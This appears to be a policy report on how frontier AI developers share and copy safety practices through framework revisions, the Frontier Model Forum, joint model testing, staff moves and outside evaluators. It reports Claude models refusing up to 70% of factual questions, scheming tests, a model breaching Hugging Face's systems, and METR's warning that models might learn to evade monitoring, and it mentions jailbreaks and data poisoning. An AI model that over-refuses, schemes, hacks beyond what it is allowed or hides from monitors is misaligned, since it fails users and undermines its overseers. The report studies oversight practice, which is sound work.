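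An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised but objected that it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same gap weakens OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's, since that promise means little unless somebody can measure both.

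Not every relaxation spread to other developers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, arguing that the danger didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR compared in December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed their coverage of nuclear weapons. OpenAI demoted the topic to further research in April 2025, and Anthropic removed it ten months later without explaining why.

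### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026 Anthropic described its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. The policy now has one list of what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights moved to the second list. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

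Anthropic's main argument is the collective action problem from the two-firm game. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

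Anthropic also gave other reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act together, but its test results were too ambiguous to do so. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the results came in. Governments had also moved slowly. RAND, the research organisation that had defined the highest security standard, said that meeting it was "currently not possible".

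In place of the old promise, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. An appendix sets out what it will do in response to rivals:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
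- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means roughly the automated-research threshold, so the two promises to delay apply only to very advanced models.

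Under their current policies, OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic takes on the second promise only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Because developers know little about one another's security, OpenAI's rule leaves strong protections in place. Anthropic's rule leaves weaker ones, since a single secretive competitor is enough to keep the second promise from taking effect.

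The third promise also depends on disclosure of details like those in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paper describes a new system for monitoring OpenAI's models during training and testing, and estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A rival can use this estimate to work out whether it has enough computing power to do the same.

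Critics worried less about Anthropic's current safeguards than about whether it would keep its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, which raised the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund shared some of this concern. They argue that a pause would have been a believable warning because it was costly, and that Anthropic won't achieve the same effect by calling the risk unacceptable in a report while carrying on. They also expected other companies to use the change as an excuse, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

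On balance they still preferred the new version, because the old promise had an exception in a footnote and they had never thought a pause likely. Keeping the promise and then using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each model added little risk, even when it added a lot. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that for more than two years the most widely copied policy in the industry seemed more binding than it was.

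Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it made clear that it may pause whenever it sees fit. It then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Its six-week training delay in November seems to have relied on its freedom to pause rather than on any rule. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as the latest on 2 December.

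OpenAI has not obviously followed the loosening. During its training slowdown in August 2026, it required stronger isolation and monitoring and announced that it would rewrite its own framework. One of its models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

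The episode shows that a model can reach a risk level before its developer has updated its safety framework as planned. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, two weeks after the company announced the rewrite. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had let some Astra training continue under its new security requirements, so whether it followed the rule depends on whether those requirements count as adequate.

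### How a herd can form around a weak practice

When twelve companies have similar policies, far fewer than twelve may have separately judged those policies to be sound. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows why.

In a simple version of the model, firms choose one after another between two practices, one of which is better. Each firm has private evidence that points to the better practice with probability 2/3. It can see what earlier firms chose but not why. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

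The first firm follows its own evidence. The second firm also follows its own evidence if it agrees with the first firm's choice, and otherwise chooses at random. If the first two firms chose the same practice, the third should copy them even when its own evidence points the other way, because their two choices outweigh its one piece of evidence. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third, which would have made the same choice whatever its evidence, so the fourth copies too. In this pattern, called an information cascade, every firm acts sensibly, but from the third firm onwards no firm's evidence has any effect.

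The first two firms' choices have these probabilities:

- both right: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- both wrong: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9
- one of each: 2/9

If the first two firms split, their choices cancel out and the third firm is in the same position as the first. The chance that the herd eventually settles on the wrong practice is therefore 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%, only slightly better than the 33% chance of error for a firm that ignores everyone else. If twelve firms pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 12% of the time.

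Cascades also start quickly, by the second firm in 78% of cases and by the fourth in 95%. Once one has started, more adopters add no information, so an outsider who sees twelve firms agree from the start should be 71% confident that they are right, the same as after the first two. If each firm's evidence is weaker, right only 55% of the time, the herd ends up wrong more often, in 43% of cases. Anthropic's account of its ambiguous tests suggests that developers' evidence about some dangers is fairly weak.

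Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI developers. Developers publish their reasons and test results as well as their choices, so a later company can learn whatever an earlier one knew and didn't keep secret. They can also change their minds, whereas each firm in the model chooses once. Anthropic, for example, went through nine versions of its policy in under three years. And a company can adopt only part of a policy, as half of the twelve did. These differences should make a lasting mistake less likely than 29%. Shared sources of evidence make one more likely, because if several companies rely on METR's advice, even their first few choices aren't separate judgements.

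A cascade is also easy to break. If somebody publishes a contrary finding, even one no stronger than a single firm's private evidence, the next firm whose own evidence also contradicts the common choice will act on that evidence, and other firms can again learn from what it does. Anthropic, the first adopter, published a finding of this kind when it admitted that its thresholds hadn't worked as hoped.

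Companies also have reasons to follow one another that the model leaves out. California and the European Union now expect large developers to have a safety framework, and a company with an unusual policy has to explain it more than one whose policy resembles everyone else's. These pressures can keep companies using a practice after they have begun to doubt it.

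## Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum and joint tests

A company that copies a rival's policy learns only what the rival chose to publish. Developers also share information privately, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. Either kind of exchange could stop firms from all adopting a weak practice by copying one another, because they share evidence as well as decisions.

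### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. These six were still its only members in May 2026. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and it runs an AI Safety Fund that has made grants to independent researchers since 2024. The Forum's mandates are to share safety information among companies and governments, develop best practices and advance the science of AI safety. They do not include inspecting or punishing members.

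Nvidia, xAI and the Chinese developers don't belong to the Forum. If the six members all learn of a new way to trick a model, they can protect their own users, but the same trick may still work on other developers' models.

### What members may share

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

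- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in what a model learns from)
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who may be responsible and how they work
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control

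Each of the six can send and receive reports. The Forum describes this as a pilot and wants to bring in other frontier companies and perhaps governments. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief the Forum released in May, lists nine permitted uses, including designing tests, improving safeguards and generating training examples that fix a known gap. These limits can't stop a member from learning about its competitors, because a warning that a rival's model has become good at hacking also reveals how far the rival has progressed.

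The Forum says its legal and technical system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with competition law. It has published little about how the system works, including who can open a report, whether recipients learn who sent it, and what happens after a leak. Felstead also found very few public details in late 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", requests that could serve an honest or a harmful purpose. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

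Outsiders can't check any of this. Neither document gives the number of reports, identifies a safeguard that changed or states how long a change took. Much of the description would fit one company sending five others a single list of jailbreaks about as well as it would fit a busy weekly exchange. Keeping the flaws secret makes sense, since a published jailbreak helps attackers. But the Forum could, without revealing any flaws, publish how many reports it handled and how many led a recipient to change something.

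### How one report might travel

Suppose testers at developer A find that their model will answer a forbidden biology question if they split the question into harmless-looking pieces. They suspect the same trick works on other companies' models, and they want to warn developer B.

A's lawyers will probably want to see the report before A shares it. They might remove anything about release dates or product plans, which competitors can't safely discuss, and check whether sharing the finding would oblige A to report it to a government. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to such duties. It keeps its own channel separate, and in slides for a workshop that May, it stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It thinks voluntary sharing is usually better for near misses and other early warnings too minor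 for a compulsory report. That may make companies more candid with one another, but it could also leave regulators unaware of the near misses.

A's managers may also hesitate, because five competitors would learn from the report how to break A's product. The easy compromise is to fix A's model before sending the warning, but this leaves the other companies' users exposed in the meantime. A has some reason to hurry, because an attack using B's model could hurt A too.

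Someone at B then has to notice the report. The Forum worries about "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context or any sign of its importance. If B's engineers try the trick and it works, they can retrain the model on examples of it, add it to their routine tests or adjust the filter that screens answers. The agreement permits all of these, but nothing the Forum has published requires them. B might decide against a fix because it would make the model refuse too many biology students, and A might never find out.

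Even fairly small obstacles add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the report has an 80% chance of getting through each of five steps: A's lawyers clear it, A's managers approve it, someone at B reads it, B reproduces the flaw, and B decides to fix it. The chance that B's safeguard changes is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A legal protection that removed both of A's obstacles would raise this only to 0.8³, or about 51%. Protecting the sender therefore solves only part of the problem when the recipient has no duty to act.

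### From private findings to published practice

The Forum also publishes issue briefs and a series of technical reports on frontier safety frameworks. One of the reports, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, came out in June 2025, following a brief on the components of frameworks in November 2024 and another on thresholds in February 2025. Both briefs predate the sharing agreement, so the report probably draws more on ordinary discussion among the members than on confidential findings.

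The work on dual-use prompts has a clearer link to the agreement. Members can pool requests that their models handled badly, look for common patterns, and use them to write guidance and test questions. The Forum plans to share some of the results more widely, but considers other material too sensitive to release. Companies outside the Forum may therefore get the general advice without the examples that make it easy to apply. Standards would then rise more among members than across the field.

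Forum members can still follow different practices after the Forum publishes one. In February 2026 the Forum issued the technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. Five months later the three leading developers, all members, still treated hacking differently in their policies, although the Forum may never have aimed for a single threshold.

### When two rivals tested each other

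In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that paying customers use, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that the tests could run. The companies studied how the models tended to behave in difficult, artificial situations and didn't try to estimate how often the same behaviour would occur in real use.

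OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for the Claude models:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | Slightly better than o3, and further ahead of the other OpenAI models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini overall |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused up to 70% of the questions, and often got the rest wrong; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
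| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving the people in charge | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. No model from either company appeared seriously misaligned.

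Some of the scores partly reflect how the tests were designed and graded. To see whether users could override an operator's instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had designed to defeat particular OpenAI models, and it acknowledged that Claude's good result was unsurprising for that reason. Attacks designed for Claude might have succeeded more often. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for errors by the grading software.

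OpenAI found that many of Anthropic's tests matched its own research priorities, and that the weaknesses they exposed were generally ones it was already working on. A few tests covered subjects OpenAI hadn't prioritised, including whistleblowing, spirituality and "bizarre behavior". Anthropic received evidence that Claude was weaker against jailbreaks and refused too often to be useful on some factual questions. It hoped the exercise would help to "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

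It's hard to tell whether the exercise made any product safer. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out, and it attributed that model's better resistance to misuse partly to a new training method of its own. The companies tested only models already on sale, so the results came too late to delay their release. Felstead considers this a shortcoming and wants deeper cooperation.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a second round of joint tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a formal agreement to test each other's models. According to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), the talks had reached the contract stage when the companies dropped the idea for unknown reasons.

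Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests several reasons such a deal might fail. A tester learns trade secrets about where a rival's model breaks, and it collects answers that it could use for distillation (training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one). These worries would have mattered less in 2025, when each company could already buy access to the other's models, but would matter much more for unreleased models.

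Liability is also an obstacle. Elon Musk, who has proposed cross-testing, remarked that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. This risk gives companies a reason to take warnings seriously, but also a reason not to ask for them. The same could apply to B in the example above, which would have A's report on file. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably can't stay voluntary, because a company that doesn't take part avoids creating a record of warnings.

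### What competition law allows

American antitrust (competition) law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means the companies' reasons ordinarily don't matter.

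Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most exchanges of safety information, joint tests and incident reports under the rule of reason. The danger is that companies might also share information such as prices or release dates, which could help them compete less fiercely.

An agreement to delay or withhold models is riskier because it looks like restricting output. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause work when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

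| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause if any party's model fails a test | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Considerable, though independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
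| Legal requirement | All obey a law that tells them to pause | None |

A company that wants everyone to slow down therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to ask the government for a rule.

Safety may also be a weak defence in an antitrust case, because the rule of reason weighs effects on competition and a judge might not count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a possible obstacle to balancing safety against competition.

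On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok models, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that much of the case rests on public statements. Leaders of the other three companies had endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. They may struggle to prove an agreement, since courts have held that rivals don't break antitrust law merely by watching one another and acting alike.

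### Proposed protections

Felstead discusses two American laws that Congress could use as models. One is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures under contract. Ventures that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. Much joint safety research would probably qualify already. But the act doesn't cover restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

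The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, with an outright exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a similar exemption for AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes their bill as covering information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The last item suggests one reason Chinese developers are unlikely to join the exchange soon. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but in September Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of 2026.

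The government could also act without Congress. The Department of Justice can tell companies in a "business review letter" how it would respond to a particular plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Under the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members held 20% of a market or less, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers would probably have met neither condition, so Felstead wants new guidelines to cover safety research explicitly. But guidance can't stop private lawsuits like the one from September, and a new administration can reverse it.

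### Whether antitrust is a barrier or an excuse

Felstead argues that fear of the law can discourage even legal cooperation, because an investigation costs money and damages a company's reputation. Anthropic asked the government for guidance as early as 2024. In his September essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The lawsuit that followed showed he had some reason to worry.

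OpenAI disagrees, and Altman told Amodei that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption. Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He pointed to airlines as an industry where competitors help one another with safety.

Others distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, far more than the waiver in Amodei's essay. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful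 companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Ehsan similarly worries that two dominant companies that certify each other through cross-testing could make it harder for newcomers to enter the market while doing little to make AI safer.

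Antitrust law is a poor excuse for failing to share jailbreaks or test one another's models. The six Forum members have exchanged information since 2025, and two of them completed a joint test that year, all without an antitrust exemption. The lawsuit doesn't change this, because it concerns an alleged agreement to slow down. Antitrust law is, however, a real barrier to a binding agreement on speed, and the companies can't remove it themselves.

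Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

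## Staff who change employers and evaluators who serve several developers

Safety practices also spread through researchers who move from one developer to another and through a few outside organisations that test models for several developers. These researchers and organisations learn things that would be hard to put in a report to the Frontier Model Forum, though contracts restrict how much they can share.

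### What a person knows that a document leaves out

In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was in print, but no laboratory he studied got the laser to work from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one.

Safety testing probably also depends on knowledge that is hard to write down. A developer can publish the questions in a biology test and the score that would worry it. It is harder to explain how to tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a skill or that the testers gave it poor tools or stopped too early. Someone who has run the test on five models will have some sense of the difference, and will also know which results changed a decision and who at other companies has struggled with the same test.

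Code is harder to take to a new job, because the old employer usually owns it. But a recruit can rewrite a test faster the second time, and some tools are free for anyone to use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has released its testing software, Inspect, for example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. A tester who moves between these organizations can therefore keep using the same tool.

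General skill of this kind isn't a trade secret. American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A researcher may take good judgement to a rival, but not a list of prompts that break the old employer's unreleased model. It is less clear what a researcher may share about failures. The law can protect the knowledge that an expensive method doesn't work, and knowing which tests are useless is one of the most helpful things a safety researcher could bring to a new employer.

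### Evidence from other industries

Since 1872 California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which stop staff from joining a rival. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology cluster around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Engineers took know-how from job to job, so each firm lost some of its own and gained some from its neighbours. Gilson's comparison of the two regions can't separate the effect of the law from other differences between them.

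Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) later tried to measure the effect, using monthly census surveys to follow college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Mobility was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law was a factor. But Californians outside the computer industry changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

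Changes in the law provide a cleaner test of how non-competes affect mobility. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when legislators repealed an older statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) tracked inventors through patent records and found that mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% compared with states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) estimated that mobility rose by 11%.

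A new employer doesn't necessarily learn much from a recruit. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal (2011) compared how often firms cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after the move, using similar patents as a control. Hiring the inventor raised citations by about 219%, so a firm that would otherwise have cited the patents 10 times cited them about 32 times. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own work, and that share stayed high for years. Much of the know-how seems to have remained with the recruits, so a firm could lose it if they left.

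These studies may overstate how easily safety practices spread between employers. Firms hire inventors to use their inventions, but a safety practice takes up the new employer's time or computing power, and the recruit may have no authority to introduce it. Leading developers also face different laws on non-competes. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, but Google DeepMind is based in London. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had bound some British staff to non-competes of up to a year.

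### Moves between AI developers

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. 10News reports that they cited concerns about governance.

There is good reason to credit a move with spreading a practice only if the new employer lacked the practice beforehand, adopted it soon after the person arrived and had no easier way to learn about it. Few of the best-known moves meet all three conditions.

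| Move | Practice | Did it follow the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI to Anthropic (2020–21) | Training models on human feedback | Yes, but the method was already public |
| The same group | Frontier safety framework | No. Anthropic's came in 2023, from METR's proposal |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic (2024) | Using AI to help people supervise stronger AI | Unclear. Anthropic had published on this in 2022 |
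| Geoffrey Irving, OpenAI to Google DeepMind to UK AISI (by 2024) | Debate between AI systems | Yes, as a research topic |
| Jasmine Wang, UK AISI to OpenAI (2025) | Safety cases | Possibly |
| Mikita Balesni, Apollo Research to OpenAI (by 2026) | Tests for scheming | No. OpenAI was already using outside tests for it |

Training on human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, spread with staff who changed employers, but it could have spread without them. Amodei had helped develop the method, and Anthropic used it from the start. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published it together in 2017, though, and companies that hired none of them adopted it too.

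Work on debate is tied more closely to one person's moves between employers. In 2018, Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge could spot the flaws. He returned to the idea at Google DeepMind, and his team at UK AISI outlined how debate might help show that a model is safe. Debate is still being researched, and no developer has made it a required test before release.

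Wang's move from UK AISI to OpenAI is the most suggestive for present-day practice. UK AISI had promoted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Wang led a team at UK AISI and then co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. However, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also written about safety cases by then, so OpenAI could have adopted the idea without her.

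Some people carry ideas through organisations that aren't developers. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded a non-profit whose testing team became METR. METR's proposal for safety frameworks then reached OpenAI from outside. *OpenAI Report Card* recounts that Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, on 9 September 2026. It is too early to tell whether he brought any practices with him.

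Nobody publishes a full count of moves between developers. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. These ratios cover engineers in general and don't show how many moved. At least seven researchers went from OpenAI to Meta in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

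If careful researchers tend to leave less careful developers for more careful ones, hiring could make developers less alike, because the less careful ones lose the people whose judgement they most need. OpenAI lost safety staff quickly in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about those risks.

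### Evaluators who see inside several companies

An outside evaluator can learn from several developers without anyone changing jobs. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named as testers the American and British government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo and the British institute, UK AISI, also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

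METR has done the most to assess the developers as a group. METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time as in earlier work, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

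METR asks four competing developers for the same evidence, which gives each of them a reason to collect it. Its published reports also show developers what it looks for. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI had monitored its internal use of models extensively and had shared incidents with METR, which other developers can read as advice. This influence adds to METR's role in proposing and comparing safety frameworks, and it means an error in METR's methods could reach every company it works with.

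Short deadlines probably push evaluators towards standard tests as well. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, miclchen reports, and METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. METR had two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Evaluators can run their existing tests in that time, but have little left to design new ones for a particular model.

Confidentiality limits what evaluators can pass on. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public account. An evaluator in this position can't tell one company how another's safeguards failed, but it can give general advice, or improve its own tests and use them on the next company's model.

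Evaluators also can't answer some of the most important questions with a brief test before release. METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that future models might appear to misbehave less because they had learned to evade monitoring. Checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Two versions of inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have met this need in different ways. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, giving rivals and critics information that only insiders had before.

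Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out narrower access. It named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

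Transluce's staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff, can refuse their requests for further access, and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. It can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work, and its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

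Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months. But the project has tight rules on conversation, which is how unwritten know-how usually spreads. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

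Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which allow Apollo to say when OpenAI won't confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 agreement that let OpenAI's communications team approve METR's text.

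Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It expects to deepen the arrangements and wants to help establish best practice for the industry. Other developers therefore have two versions of these arrangements they could copy, and OpenAI's is less demanding.

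### Dependence on goodwill

Evaluators can spread practices only while developers give them access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to demand that access. In September 2026, in a dispute that neither the institute nor the developers had started, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

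A developer could also buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it would be more valuable as an independent company. If the deal had gone through, OpenAI's rivals would have had good reason to stop working with Goodfire.

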